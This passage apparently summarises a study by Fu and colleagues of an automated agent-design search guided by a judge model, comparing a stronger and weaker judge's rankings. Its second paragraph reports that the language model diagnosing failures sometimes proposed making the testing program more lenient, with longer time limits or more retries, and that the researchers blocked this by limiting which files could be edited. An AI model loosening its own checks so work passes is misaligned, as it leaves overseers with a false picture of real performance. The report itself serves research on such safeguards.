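Fu and colleagues ran only one search with this judge and one without it, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. They also tried a weaker judge. Across 20 fully tested versions, both judges' rankings had a correlation of about 0.7 with the true results. But among its own top five versions, the stronger judge put every pair in the right order, while the weaker one got only half the pairs right. The search with the weaker judge still found a version that scored 34.5%, although the judge hadn't ranked it first.

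In a separate set of programming tests, the language model that diagnosed the agent's failures during the search also sometimes proposed edits that would have made the testing program more lenient, such as longer time limits or more retries. Fu and colleagues blocked these changes by restricting which files the agent could change and rejecting edits to the testing code.
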